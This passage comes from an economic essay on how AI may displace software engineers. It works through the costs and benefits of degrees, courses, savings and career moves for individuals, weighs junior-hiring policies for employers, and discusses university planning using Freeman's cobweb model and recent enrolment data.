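The smaller ratio is the safer assumption if AI displaces only developers. They hold 698,000 jobs, about 0.4% of all American jobs, so losing those jobs couldn't push national unemployment from below 6% to above 8%. The larger ratio becomes plausible if AI displaces workers in many occupations at once, or if a laid-off engineer's prospects depend on the market for engineers rather than the national one.

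Neither ratio counts newcomers, who lose about 330,000 more openings in the slow case. If each layoff costs 1.4 years' pay, each extra newcomer shut out would have to lose more than two years of a developer's pay to cancel out the slow case's advantage. Some graduates might lose that much if they had spent four years and a lot of money on a degree, but the experience of young women after the switch to mechanical telephone exchanges suggests that most newcomers would lose less.

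### How far the past applies to AI

The most serious objection is that AI may automate neighbouring occupations at the same time. Young women who would earlier have become telephone operators could become secretaries because no machine was yet replacing secretaries. According to TechInformed, the Bureau of Labor Statistics now places 206 occupations in its highest category of exposure to AI, including web developers and customer service representatives. AI can help with or complete more of the tasks in these occupations, but that doesn't mean the jobs will disappear. The bureau does expect employment to fall by 2035 in some neighbouring occupations, by 7.3% for computer programmers and 4.1% for network and systems administrators.

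If no other occupation had room, the only developers to leave voluntarily would be the 1.7% a year who stop working. Halving demand would then require laying off 47% of the original workforce over two years, or 34% over ten. A slower decline helps mainly by giving developers time to move to other occupations, so without those openings it would prevent only 27% of the layoffs, compared with 73% at the usual exit rate.

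Revelio Labs, which sells workforce data, has some evidence that workers are moving into careers with strong demand instead of leaving the labour force. That evidence covers the early stage of adoption, when AI can do only part of most jobs, so it is weak evidence of what would happen if AI could do nearly all of them.

The historical studies can also miss losses from a very broad shock, because they all compare people whose work a machine or a foreign competitor replaced with similar people whose work was unaffected. If AI lowered everyone's pay by 10%, such a comparison would find no effect. Lehr and Restrepo's model likewise assumes that wages on the unaffected islands rise. They mention software engineers as people who might gain from the automation of sales jobs, which shows how quickly an occupation can go from gaining from automation to being threatened by it.

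AI may also keep improving while people retrain. A telephone operator replaced by a mechanical exchange in 1930 could safely retrain as a secretary, because the exchange couldn't type. If an engineer spends two years qualifying as a data scientist, AI may be able to do that job too by then. A slower transition reduces this risk only if AI is advancing slowly. If companies are just slow to adopt it, the engineer could qualify for work that AI can already do.

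In some ways, developers are better placed than the workers in most of these studies. They earn far more, so many can save before a layoff, and their degrees qualify them for more jobs than an operator's training did. But higher pay also means they can lose more. A developer who becomes a computer systems analyst would take a pay cut of about 22% at the median, and one who ends up on the median American wage would lose 63%. Edin and colleagues found modest losses in Sweden, where displaced workers could rely on stronger retraining and unemployment insurance than most Americans have.

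## What a student or a working engineer can do

An individual engineer can't slow a fall in demand, and few can count on Swedish levels of insurance. But engineers can decide what to learn, how much to save and whether to leave. To compare these options, it helps to write down how much money and time each one takes, its lead time (how long it takes to have an effect), how many years of benefit it gives under an early and a late date, and whether it is reversible.

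The table does this for displacement in exactly two or ten years. Here displacement means the date when the job or training stops paying this person, which may differ from the date for the whole occupation. The costs are assumptions.

| Option | Cost | Lead time | Benefit if displaced at year 2 | Benefit if displaced at year 10 | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn to work with AI agents | Evenings | 1–2 months | Nearly 2 years | Nearly 10 years | Little to reverse |
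| Spend $15,000 a year less | Holidays, a newer car | None | $30,000 more in the bank | $150,000 more in the bank | Yes |
| One-year course | $40,000 | 1 year | 1 year of higher pay | 9 years | No |
| Four-year degree | $160,000 | 4 years | None | 6 years | Only by stopping partway |
| Move to a safer job | $30,000 a year in lost pay | Several months | No layoff in year 2 | No layoff in year 10 | Hard after a few years |

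Nobody needs a forecast to choose the top two rows, because they pay off under either date. The other three depend on it.

### What a course and a degree are worth

Suppose the course and the degree each raise pay by $30,000 a year, from the end of training until displacement. That is a reasonable figure for a technical qualification. Deming and Noray (2020), in *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers*, found that American computing and engineering graduates earn about 45% more than other graduates early in their careers, or $30,000 more for someone who would otherwise earn $67,000. Suppose also that money loses 3% of its value for each year of waiting, so that $30,000 received in ten years is worth about $22,000 today.

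If displacement is certain to come at year two, the one-year course returns about $29,000 in today's money, less than its $40,000 cost, and the four-year degree returns nothing. If displacement is certain to come at year ten, the course returns about $230,000 and the degree about $146,000, slightly less than the degree costs.

Real forecasts give a median rather than a certain date. The simplest way to use one is to assume a constant hazard rate, which means that displacement is equally likely in each year that it hasn't yet happened. The rate is ln 2 ÷ the median, or 0.35 for a two-year median and 0.07 for a ten-year one. These work out at a 29% and a 7% chance of displacement within any one year. With r for the discount rate, h for the hazard rate and T for the years of training:

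value today = yearly gain × e^(−(r + h) × T) ÷ (r + h)

| Investment | Cost | Displaced at year 2 for certain | Two-year median | Displaced at year 10 for certain | Ten-year median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-year course | $40,000 | $29,000 | $55,000 | $230,000 | $274,000 |
| Four-year degree | $160,000 | $0 | $18,000 | $146,000 | $203,000 |

If the median time to displacement is two years, the engineer still has a 25% chance of earning the higher pay after four years and a 6% chance after eight. Counting these longer cases nearly doubles the value of the course, turning a loss into a modest gain. They add far less to the value of the degree, because there is a 75% chance that displacement comes before the student graduates. On these numbers, the course pays for itself if the median is longer than about 19 months, and the degree if it is longer than about eight years.

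The earlier displacement example, in which AI eliminates a fifth of software jobs, had a median date of 2033, or 2037 with some weight on Narayanan and Kapoor's view. The degree is worth about $139,000 if displacement is seven years away and $222,000 if it is eleven, so it loses money in the first case and makes money in the second. Losing a fifth of jobs would not end the degree's financial benefit for everyone, though newcomers would probably lose more than their share of the jobs.

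A constant hazard rate is a simplification, but a fairly reasonable one. It puts the 90% date 3.3 times as far away as the median, compared with about 2.9 times in Kokotajlo's August forecast for the Automated Coder and nearly 10 times in Halstead's. Someone who expects a tail as long as Halstead's should therefore value training more highly than the table shows.

### Gains that outlast the occupation

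The degree is worth much more if part of its benefit survives displacement. Suppose $10,000 of the $30,000 a year comes from general abilities that any employer would pay for, and lasts until 36 years after graduation. With a two-year median, the degree is then worth about $207,000 instead of $18,000. A lasting gain of only $7,500 a year would cover its cost. The hardest question about a degree may be how much of its value depends on software jobs, rather than when AI will arrive.

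Deming and Noray found that computing and engineering graduates who work outside technical jobs earn more than other graduates, and that their advantage grows with age. They acknowledge that this could be partly because these subjects attract more able students. Their data also come from a period when other office jobs were plentiful, and AI that automates all white-collar work would remove much of this advantage too.

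A course can also improve the job that an engineer falls back on. Suppose a displaced engineer would earn roughly the median American wage, about $50,000, and a one-year course in another field would raise that to $80,000. The gain of $30,000 a year would start at displacement, whereas a gain in engineering pay would end then. Over the next 20 years, it is worth about $367,000 if the median time to displacement is two years and $190,000 if it is ten.

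An early date makes training for the current job less valuable and training for a fallback more valuable. Someone who expects a late date can postpone the fallback training, because a ten-year median implies only a 29% chance of displacement in the next five years. Either way, the fallback helps only if AI won't take over that work at about the same time.

### Skills that lose their value

Technical skills went out of date quickly even before AI could write much code. Deming and Noray compared 22.7 million American job advertisements from 2007 and 2019. They counted a skill as new if it was at least 20 times as common in 2019 or hadn't existed in 2007, and as obsolete if it had disappeared or become at least five times rarer. In 2019, 47% of advertisements for computing and mathematical jobs asked for at least one new skill, while under 20% did in education and law. About 16% of the 2007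 computing advertisements asked for a skill that was obsolete by 2019.

The pay advantage of computing and engineering graduates shrinks from 45% to 33% by age 50. The share working in computing and engineering jobs also falls, from 59% at age 26 to 41% at age 50, as many leave, mostly for management. The pay advantage fades fastest for people who enter technical jobs from other subjects, falling from nearly 40% to 20% within a decade. These figures compare people of different ages in the same surveys rather than following individuals, but the overall pattern held in several datasets.

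An advantage that halves in ten years loses expected value as fast as a lasting one with a ten-year median for displacement. If both apply, the one-year course is worth about $161,000 instead of $274,000. With a two-year median, fading skills reduce its value only from $55,000 to $46,000, because the job will probably disappear before the skills are outdated. Someone who expects early displacement can reasonably learn whatever employers want this year, including tools that will soon be obsolete, while someone who expects it later should pay more for mathematics, systems design or knowledge of an industry.

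The dot-com boom is the closest precedent for people joining a field at the height of its popularity. *Technology Boom, Labor Reallocation, and Human Capital Depreciation* (Hombert and Matray, 2021) uses French employment records from the late 1990s, when a third of skilled newcomers to the labour market joined the information and communication technology sector. These newcomers started on wages 5% higher than those of similar people in other sectors, but were earning 6% less fifteen years later. In a later version, *Innovation Booms, Easy Financing, and Human Capital Accumulation*, Hombert and Matray (2026) attribute the reversal to skills that went out of date faster. Job losses, weak demand for technology services and differences in who joined don't explain it. Investors had also put disproportionate amounts of money into the firms whose workers later lost the most productivity, so a well-funded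 employer isn't necessarily a good place to learn.

A 6% discount on the median developer's pay is about $8,000 a year. That is unpleasant but much smaller than the cost of a mass layoff, so the French evidence is more useful for choosing which skills to learn than for deciding whether to enter the field.

Fast change has sometimes helped beginners. In the 1980s, as computers spread through workplaces, young technical workers' pay advantage over older ones rose from almost nothing to as much as 24%. New tools made recent training more valuable and older skills less so. AI may be different because it does the work that firms used to give to recent graduates.

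### Advice from people who expect early and late dates

In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan says that people who think AI will replace everything they do within a few years should perhaps build wealth as quickly as possible, before their skills become irrelevant. He thinks AI will instead amplify what people can do, so he argues that this is the best time to build skills, especially those that complement AI.

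Todd (2025), in *The skills AI will make more valuable (and how to learn them)*, gives an earlier date for AI but still favours building skills. He argues that automating part of a job tends to raise the value of the remaining parts, so he recommends learning the skills AI is about to make scarce. These include applying AI to real problems, leadership, judging what people will like, and physical skills in unpredictable places. He is cautious about PhDs and medicine but not about one or two years of training, which fits the calculation above. He also suspects that spending a month or two learning to code has become more valuable, even if spending years on it has become less so, because AI tools let beginners do useful work sooner.

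In a May 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Todd described three scenarios. In the first, general AI arrives around 2028 to 2030. In the second, bottlenecks push automated AI research into the early 2030s. In the third, progress stalls for perhaps several decades. He advises younger people to plan mainly for the second, since they can do little in the first, while established people can concentrate on the earliest. He is discussing how much good a career can do rather than how much it pays, but the reasoning about experience is similar. With only two years to work, a graduate has few skills to offer, while a senior engineer already has useful ones.

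Those who expect slower change are more optimistic about computing degrees, though several work at universities that sell those degrees. Elizabeth Mynatt, a computing dean, says in Northeastern University's *With AI turning the tech world upside down...* that in many ways there has never been a better time to join the field. Cooper reports in *Should you still major in computer science?* that Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, has said he wouldn't major in computer science now. Huang isn't neutral either, because Nvidia sells the chips AI runs on.

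The two camps agree more about daily work than about dates. Todd, Narayanan and Mynatt all recommend learning to direct AI, and none of them recommends a career built on turning clear instructions into code. They disagree mainly about long commitments, so an engineer planning only two months ahead can ignore the dispute.

### A student choosing a degree

A student partway through a degree has already paid for some of it, so only the remaining cost matters in deciding whether to finish. The table uses the same assumptions as before, at $40,000 a year.

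| Years left | Remaining cost | Value with a two-year median | Value with a ten-year median | Median needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40,000 | $55,000 | $274,000 | 1.6 years |
| 2 | $80,000 | $38,000 | $248,000 | 3.4 years |
| 3 | $120,000 | $26,000 | $224,000 | 5.5 years |
| 4 | $160,000 | $18,000 | $203,000 | 7.9 years |

A final-year student should finish even if their median forecast for AI replacing software engineers is two years away. Todd also thinks most students should finish, and usually advises against dropping out without an offer of paid work. The case for finishing is weaker for a second-year student who is sure that replacement will come early, unless the degree has value outside software. A student who starts now can decide each summer whether to continue.

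Most applicants are choosing between subjects rather than deciding whether to get a degree, so tuition is similar and they can compare the gains from each subject. Suppose computing offers an advantage of $30,000 a year until displacement, and another subject offers a smaller advantage that lasts a whole career. If the median time to displacement is two years, the other subject is the better choice when its advantage is more than about $900 a year. If the median is ten years, its advantage must be more than about $10,400 a year. This makes it attractive to combine computing with a subject such as biology or accounting. Hany Farid, a computer scientist at Berkeley, now urges students to become competent in several fields, according to TechSpot's *Computer science went from a sure bet to an industry in turmoil*.

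Switching to a trade is not an obvious choice. In an interview for 80,000 Hours (Qureshi, 2026), Todd says a student who could become a consultant shouldn't retrain as a plumber, because white-collar pay is still so much higher that trade pay could take a long time to overtake it. He would more readily recommend a trade to someone already undecided about college. Nursing is also hard to enter because training places are scarce, according to a Fortune (2026) report on Goldman Sachs research.

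Falling interest in computing may also help those who still study it. The computer scientist Emanuele Viola recalls in *Now it is a great time to study whatever computer science will...* (2026) that the field was at its low point in 2008, when people were telling teenagers to study biology or law instead. Students who entered it then graduated into a very good market. A slump can be a poor guide to the market four years later, but demand for programmers recovered after 2008 because software spread and no machine could yet write it.

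### A junior looking for a first job

Junior hiring has fallen sharply, so a graduate may be displaced before the occupation as a whole. A one-year master's degree, a common way to wait out a bad market, pays for itself only if the median time to displacement is at least 19 months, and a graduate who can't find work now may already face a shorter time than that. A master's makes more sense if it leads to a different occupation or comes with a paid placement.

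In *We are all Product Engineers now*, Voss uses a distinction from the payroll researchers to explain who is losing ground. Young workers have lost ground in occupations that rely on written knowledge, which AI can learn from text, while experienced workers have gained in occupations where people learn by doing the job. Juniors should therefore try to gain the knowledge that comes from doing the job quickly, by talking to customers, handling failures and seeing which decisions went wrong.

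AI makes it harder for junior engineers to build judgement. In *The Agent-Era Career*, Osmani describes building his by writing routine code and fixing bugs, work that agents now do. A junior can still get some of that practice by attempting a problem before handing it to an agent, then comparing the two solutions. This is slower, and an employer who wants output this week may not allow it, so the junior may have to do it on personal projects.

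Todd recommends small, growing organisations, especially start-ups that apply AI, because newcomers there get varied responsibilities sooner. They are also among the hardest places to get hired. Voss cites a 75% fall in entry-level hiring at early-stage start-ups since 2019, a steeper fall than at the big technology companies. Hospitals, manufacturers and local governments may be better prospects because they have old systems and staff who can't specify what they need. Deming and Noray's findings suggest that a computing graduate loses little in the long run by working outside the technology industry.

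Mei Nagappan, who teaches software engineering, calls the cut in junior hiring "very short-sighted" in the University of Waterloo's *Is software engineering dead?*. If he is right, companies will run short of senior engineers in the 2030s. That shortage would benefit juniors who manage to stay in the field until then, but it won't help them cover their living costs in 2027.

### A senior engineer, and the cost of leaving too early

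An experienced engineer has more to lose by leaving. A developer on median pay who becomes a computer systems analyst gives up about $30,000 a year. If displacement comes at year ten, leaving today costs about $259,000 in today's money. If it doesn't come within 20 years, the cost is about $451,000.

Leaving early does avoid a layoff. Suppose an engineer who waits to be displaced ends up in the same analyst job, but only after a year without work, which costs $106,000 in analyst's pay. If the median time to displacement is ten years, the chance of displacement in the coming year is 7%, so staying earns an extra $30,000 at an expected cost of about $7,000. If the median is two years, the chance is 29% and the expected cost is about $31,000, so the choice is roughly even. If the job search would take two years instead of one, leaving makes sense for any median below about four and a half years.

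An engineer who stays can repeat this calculation every year and still leave later. Returning after several years away is harder because the skills in job advertisements change quickly. The main argument against waiting is that other engineers may leave at the same time. In the fast case, neighbouring occupations would have far too few openings for them, and a search that takes a year today could take three. But the analyst's job might disappear along with the engineer's, in which case leaving would gain nothing.

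Past predictions of automation show that workers can leave an occupation too early. Todd recounts that cash machines spread through American banks in the mid-1990s and cut the number of tellers per branch from 21 to 13. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and the number of tellers kept rising until 2008. A teller who left in 1996 to escape the machines left twelve years before the peak. Radiologists have heard for years that AI would replace them, yet Qureshi reports that their employment is up and that they earn around $500,000 a year in the United States, partly because they spend only about a third of their time analysing images. But teller jobs did decline once online banking arrived, so an occupation that survives partial automation can still lose jobs when automation becomes more complete.

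Changing the mix of work is often better than leaving. Engineers have long done this in their thirties and forties by moving into management, and Voss thinks similar work may last, namely deciding what to build and what counts as good. An engineer who spends 80% of the week on well-specified tickets and 20% with customers could aim to reverse those shares within a year. The change requires little sacrifice, is useful whether replacement comes in two years or ten, and teaches skills that a fallback employer would value.

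The fallback matters more for older engineers. Goldman Sachs found, according to Fortune, that young workers have usually adapted to new technology more easily, while those already locked into an exposed occupation are less able to retrain. A 50-year-old engineer who expects AI to replace engineers soon would probably gain more from a year of training for another field than from another programming certificate.

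### How much to save

Cutting spending increases savings and makes them last longer. An engineer who takes home $100,000 a year and spends $70,000 would save $60,000 in two years, ignoring interest, which would last about ten months. If the engineer spent $55,000 a year instead, the savings would be $90,000 and last almost 20 months. After ten years, the savings would last about eight years at the lower spending level, compared with a little over four at the higher one.

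People who expect AGI soon disagree about saving money. *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI* says AI as capable as educated people is likely within a decade. It recommends emergency savings, but advises readers in their thirties or younger to favour spending money now over saving it for after 2050, on the grounds that AI will either make everyone much richer or kill them. A commenter replies that people should build up capital for when their labour is worth almost nothing.

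The dispute is mostly about retirement savings. An engineer worried about a layoff in 2029 would need money that year, and both sides would recommend building a reserve. It should be in cash or something equally safe. Shares in AI companies could rise as AI replaces engineers, which would make them a useful hedge for longer-term savings. But a crash in those shares could also cause layoffs across the industry, and the engineer would then lose the job and the savings at the same time.

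### An engineer on a work visa or with heavy debts

An engineer on a work visa who is laid off can lose the right to stay in the country. Suppose the visa allows two months to find a new sponsor. If half of laid-off engineers find work within three months, and the chance of finding work stays the same each week for those still looking, about 37% will find it within two months. If a crowded market doubles the time it takes half of them to find work to six months, only about 21% will. A visa holder should therefore prepare for an earlier date than a citizen with the same forecast.

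Permanent residence removes most of this risk, but the application can take years and may take longer than a degree. Todd (2024), in *How can an ordinary person prepare for AGI?*, lists immigration among the time-sensitive goals to pursue before AI progress accelerates. An engineer might accept lower pay from an employer who will sponsor residence now. A pay cut of $10,000 a year for three years costs $30,000, which is small compared with the income lost in a forced move to a country where engineers earn half as much. The engineer should ask an immigration lawyer how a layoff would affect a pending application, which depends on the country and the stage of the application.

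Debt shortens the time that savings last. An engineer with $90,000 saved and living costs of $55,000 a year can last almost 20 months without work, but loan payments of $2,500 a month cut that to less than 13. Paying off a credit card that charges 20% is a better use of spare money than almost any course. With a low-rate mortgage, it is usually safer to build a year's reserve before paying extra, because an engineer can't easily borrow the money back after losing a job.

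New borrowing deserves the most caution. *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (Mowshowitz, 2023) advises people who fear an early date to keep saving and pursuing their careers, and warns against plans that rely on large debts, since the debts come due even if the prediction is wrong. A $160,000 loan for a degree also has to be repaid whether displacement comes in two years or ten, so to justify the degree, a student who must borrow needs a later median forecast for displacement, or a lower price, than one who has the money.

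## What employers and universities can do

A computing degree that starts in 2026 pays off only if companies still hire junior engineers in 2030. A junior engineer initially costs more than they produce and takes years to become a senior, so a company that expects AI to replace seniors by then has little reason to hire one. Universities also commit money to professors, buildings and courses years ahead.

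### A three-year stop in junior hiring

Suppose a firm has 200 senior engineers and ten of them leave each year. It replaces them by training juniors, which takes five years. In January 2027 the firm decides that AI is about to take over engineering, and it hires no juniors for three years. The effect doesn't show until 2032, because the juniors already in training keep moving up. From 2032 to 2034, thirty senior engineers leave and the firm has no newly trained engineers to replace them. Juniors hired in 2030 won't be senior until 2035.

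Suppose each junior costs $90,000 more than they produce over the five years, counting the time seniors spend teaching them. The hiring stop then saves $2.7 million. If AI has meanwhile eliminated 40 of the firm's senior posts, a fifth of the total, the firm doesn't need the thirty people it didn't hire. If it hasn't, the firm must recruit thirty seniors from other companies. Suppose the first five each year cost $100,000 each in fees and extra pay, and the next five cost $200,000 each because the firm has to outbid more rivals. Recruiting all thirty then costs $4.5 million, $1.8 million more than the firm saved.

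| Junior hiring, 2027–2029 | If the firm no longer needs the seniors | If it does |
|---|---|---|
| Ten a year, as before | No change | No change |
| Five a year | Gains $1.35 million | Loses $0.15 million |
| None | Gains $2.7 million | Loses $1.8 million |

In the earlier displacement example, the chance that AI will have eliminated a fifth of software jobs by the end of 2033 was 52.5%, or about 37% with some weight on Narayanan and Kapoor's view. At 52.5%, the full stop gains $0.56 million on average and the half stop gains $0.64 million. At 37%, the full stop loses $0.15 million and the half stop gains $0.40 million. A full stop is the best choice only for a firm that puts the chance above 55%. A half stop does well because a small gap is cheap to fill and the firm can review the decision every year.

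### Why firms that can poach train too few

The example also shows why a firm might train too few juniors even without AI. If a third of its trainees leave for other companies as soon as they become senior, it has to train fifteen to keep ten, at a cost of $135,000 for each one it keeps. Recruiting five seniors a year at $100,000 each is cheaper. The firm pays to train the people who leave and gets nothing back, so every company would prefer that someone else did the training.

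Poaching moves a vacancy from one company to another without adding an engineer. If most companies stop hiring juniors at the same time, they will be bidding for the same few seniors in 2032. A firm therefore has more reason to keep hiring juniors when its competitors cut back. Suppose the competition doubles the cost of recruiting. Stopping junior hiring entirely then loses $6.3 million if the firm turns out to need the seniors, and halving it loses $1.65 million. At a 52.5% chance of displacement, neither cut is worth making, and the firm does best by hiring ten juniors a year as before.

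### Companies that cut and rehired

Some companies have already found that they cut too many jobs, though in the best-known cases they wanted experienced people back. Ford said in June that it had hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers after its AI quality-control tools fell short (Bussewitz, 2026, *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants...*). Klarna, a Swedish payments company, began recruiting human customer service staff again in 2025, and its chief executive admitted that it had gone too far in relying on a chatbot to cut costs. The Washington Times (2026) reported in March that e-commerce and financial technology companies had quietly rehired some software engineers because of customer complaints. Other managers found that AI cost far more than they had planned, according to Recruiting News Network.

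Nobody knows how common such reversals are. The research firm Forrester found that 55% of employers regret cutting jobs for AI, and it expects half of those layoffs to be reversed, with the jobs returning offshore or at lower wages (Stan, 2026, *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced*). TechSpot reports that in other surveys, roughly a third of companies had rehired or expressed regret. Employers who regret layoffs may not rehire, and an engineer whose job returns in another country at lower pay has still lost it.

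Reversals are also expensive. Orgvue, which sells workforce-planning software, estimates that after counting severance, unemployment insurance and other costs, a company spends $1.27 for every $1 it saves through layoffs (Axios, 2025, *"Boomerang" hires suggest AI layoffs aren't sticking*). A hiring freeze is tempting because it avoids severance, but it also stops the kind of training that, decades ago, produced the 350 veterans Ford found. The resulting shortage appears years later and is harder to reverse.

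### Companies that hired more juniors

IBM plans to triple its entry-level hiring in the United States in 2026, including software developers. In IBM's *The bottom rung returns as AI reshapes entry-level jobs*, its head of human resources, Nickle LaMoreaux, makes the same argument as the worked example, that if the company stops hiring juniors, "the well simply dries up" in three to five years. She also told a conference that AI can do most of the entry-level jobs of two or three years ago, so the company has to rewrite every job (Axios, 2026, *IBM plans to triple entry-level hiring this year because of AI*). IBM's junior developers now spend less time coding and more with clients, according to Business Report's *IBM bets on young talent as AI reshapes the workforce*.

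IBM has not disclosed how many people this means, according to The Edge Singapore, and tripling a small intake is easy. The company also sells AI and advice on using it, so it benefits if people believe that AI and junior staff work well together. Other companies have announced smaller changes. The consultancy McKinsey planned to hire 12% more people in North America in 2026, and the outsourcing firm Cognizant is recruiting more graduates from outside technical subjects, according to IBM. Dropbox is expanding its internship and graduate programmes, as TechRadar's *IBM says it will actually start hiring entry-level human workers* reports.

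These announcements don't outweigh the payroll records, which show young workers in exposed occupations still losing ground in June. IBM cites a survey in which 67% of chief executives said AI was increasing their entry-level headcount. This is hard to reconcile with the payroll records, unless the executives had in mind other kinds of entry-level work or plans they hadn't carried out.

Companies that keep their junior engineers need another way to teach them, because AI agents now do the routine work they used to learn from. Matt Beane, who studies technology and skills at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and runs a company that sells training tools, suggests scoring each task by how much AI speeds it up and how much a person learns from it. Managers can then automate the tasks that teach nothing and keep juniors on the ones that teach a lot. He also recommends small teams in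 which a senior engineer gives several newcomers a problem far too hard for them, lets them work on it with AI for a few days, and questions them about their choices. Training each newcomer costs less this way because one senior can teach several at once.

### Why universities are always late

Universities react more slowly than employers. If a university begins planning a new degree in January 2027 and takes two years to design and approve it, the first students will start in autumn 2029 and graduate in 2033. If displacement comes at the end of 2028, the degree will be obsolete before anyone enrols. If it comes at the end of 2036, four classes will have graduated into the occupation.

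Buildings and professors take even longer to change. In 2018, Dartmouth College conceived a $200 million expansion to house its computing department. According to MarketWatch's *Colleges raced to build massive computer-science departments* (2026), the building opened in 2022, a year after the number of students majoring in the subject peaked at 263, and by 2026 the number had fallen to 212. Many universities hired temporary teachers during the boom and can let them go. Those that hired permanent ones are "kind of stuck", in the words of the former college president Brian Rosenberg. Ten tenured professors at an assumed $200,000 a year each, including benefits, cost $60 million over thirty years.

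Universities have good reasons not to revise their courses for every change in AI. Michael Clarkson, a computer scientist at Cornell, told MarketWatch that courses need a huge investment in training course assistants and in professors' own knowledge. A department that had rebuilt its degree around the AI tools of 2023 would have had to rebuild it again by now.

### Freeman's cobweb

The delay between choosing a subject and graduating can by itself create shortages and gluts. *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers* (Freeman, 1976) describes this cycle. When engineers' starting pay is high, many students choose engineering. They graduate about four years later, and the surplus lowers pay. Fewer students then choose engineering, so four years after that employers run short and pay rises again.

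In a simple version, let r be the percentage by which enrolment rises for each 1% rise in starting pay, and k the percentage by which starting pay falls for each 1% more graduates. Then:

pay gap in four years = −(r × k) × pay gap today

The pay gap is how far starting pay is above or below its normal level. Suppose r is 1.6, k is 0.5, and pay in 2026 is 10% below normal.

| Year | Starting pay compared with normal | New enrolment compared with normal |
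|---|---|---|
| 2026 | −10% | −16% |
| 2030 | +8% | +13% |
| 2034 | −6% | −10% |
| 2038 | +5% | +8% |

The swings shrink because r × k is 0.8. If it were above 1, they would grow. On these numbers, a student who starts a computing degree in 2026, when others are avoiding the field, graduates into a shortage in 2030, with pay 8% above normal. But if AI has by then cut what employers will pay for the same number of graduates by 20%, pay is 12% below normal and there is no shortage.

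The model has a decent record for engineers. *Engineering undergraduate enrollment and the engineering labor market* (1988), a Virginia Tech thesis, repeated Freeman's analysis for 1948 to 1972 and extended it to 1986. The model tracked enrolment accurately, and the strongest influences on enrolment included research spending and how engineers' starting pay compared with other graduates'.

Two things have weakened the cycle since. According to an appendix published by the US National Academies, students who look ahead instead of going by today's pay shorten the swings, and temporary visas let employers bring in engineers within a year. AI may also weaken the cycle. Kuehn and Salzman, who study the engineering workforce, attribute the sharp pay rises in a shortage partly to firms' difficulty in finding substitutes for engineers' skills. A firm that can give an AI agent some of a missing engineer's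 work has less reason to bid up pay.

### Do the newest enrolment figures fit?

Computing enrolment is falling fast. The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (29 October 2026) shows double-digit falls at every level, although enrolment across all subjects barely changed. The figures may be revised, but the decline has steepened since the spring, when Fortune reported a fall of 8.4% at four-year institutions. The table adds 2025 figures from the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*, which covers university computing departments.

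| Group | Period | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Computing undergraduates, four-year institutions | Autumn 2026 | −12.4% |
| Computing undergraduates, two-year institutions | Autumn 2026 | −12.3% |
| Computing graduate students | Autumn 2026 | −10.4% |
| Health undergraduates, four-year institutions | Autumn 2026 | +6.2% |
| New computer science majors, 83 departments | 2025 | −12.9% |
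| Computer science bachelor's degrees, same departments | 2025 | +12.8% |
| New bachelor's majors in all computing fields | 2025 | +1.2% |

Much of this looks like a cobweb cycle, with students reacting to the job market about two years late. Software job postings peaked in 2022, but the number of new computer science majors kept rising until 2024. Departments then awarded a record 32,266 degrees in 2025, just as junior openings were disappearing. The fall in enrollment is large enough to matter, but it isn't a collapse. According to MarketWatch, there were 148,886 computer science students on four-year courses in 2018, 232,539 in 2024 and 206,442 in 2025. A further 12.4% fall would leave about 181,000, still a fifth more than in 2018.

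The rest fits less well, because Freeman's students respond to pay, while today's seem to be responding partly to a forecast about AI. Mehran Sahami, who chairs computer science at Stanford, attributes his department's decline both to layoffs and to the belief that AI will write more of the code. If students are right about AI, there will be fewer openings as well as fewer graduates in 2030, and no shortage. If they are wrong, there will be a shortage, as Freeman described. Enrolment falls in both cases, so a university can't tell from its applications when AI will replace software engineers.

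Some students have also switched rather than left, and the National Student Clearinghouse finds them moving to applied, data-focused and health-related programmes. The number of new majors across all computing fields was roughly flat in 2025, though that figure covers a different set of departments from the one for computer science alone. The Computing Research Association blames the fall in master's students partly on visa problems. Fewer visas would also remove one factor that damps the cobweb cycle.

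The cycle may be faster than four years, because many American students choose their major after they arrive. Carleton College in Minnesota has 73 computer science majors in its final year and 34 in the year below. The number of computing degrees awarded at Stanford had already fallen by almost 14% in 2026 (Bensen, 2026, *Fewer computer science students graduate from Stanford*). Employers who recruit from colleges like these could face a shortage of graduates by 2028 if their junior openings shrink more slowly than the classes do.

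### Plans that suit both dates

The table compares responses that do reasonably well under either date with responses whose success depends on the date. All the costs are assumptions except the cost of Dartmouth's building.

| Response | Cost | Displacement in two years | Displacement in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer halves junior hiring and reviews it yearly | $0.15 million if seniors are still easy to recruit | Saves $1.35 million | Fifteen posts to fill from outside |
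| Employer offers paid one-year apprenticeships | $40,000 each | Loses at most a year's cost on those it doesn't keep | Keeps its supply of seniors |
| Employer stops junior hiring for three years | $1.8–6.3 million if wrong | Saves $2.7 million | Thirty posts to fill from outside |
| University rewrites ten short modules a year | $300,000 a year | Reaches final-year students within months | Keeps up with new tools |
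| University broadens the degree | Fewer advanced computing courses | Graduates have a second subject | Slightly weaker specialists |
| University adds a building or permanent staff | $200 million; $60 million for ten professors | Empty rooms and idle staff | Has the capacity if students return |
| University closes the department | Years to rebuild | Saves salaries | Misses the recovery |

An apprenticeship mainly gives a firm more time to decide whether to keep a junior engineer. If $40,000 of a junior's $90,000 training cost falls in the first year, the firm risks $400,000 on a class of ten before it decides whether to continue, instead of $900,000. The firm could also lay off an ordinary junior after a year, but an apprentice knows the end date in advance and leaves with a year's pay and experience. Apprentices still carry much of the risk, and the arrangement is fair only if the firm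 tells them so at the start.

Short modules let a department teach AI tools, which keep changing, in courses it expects to discard, while algorithms, mathematics and systems stay in the permanent degree. Broader degrees are in demand because more students from other subjects now want some computing, as ABC News' *AI boom means everyone wants to dabble in computer science* (2026) describes. Teaching these students would also give work to professors who have lost students from their own major.

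New AI degrees are riskier than they look. In autumn 2025, computing enrolment fell across the University of California except at San Diego, the only campus to have added an AI major (Loizos, 2026, *The great computer science exodus*). A single campus is weak evidence, and its enrolment reflects what applicants want, which may not be what employers want when those students graduate.

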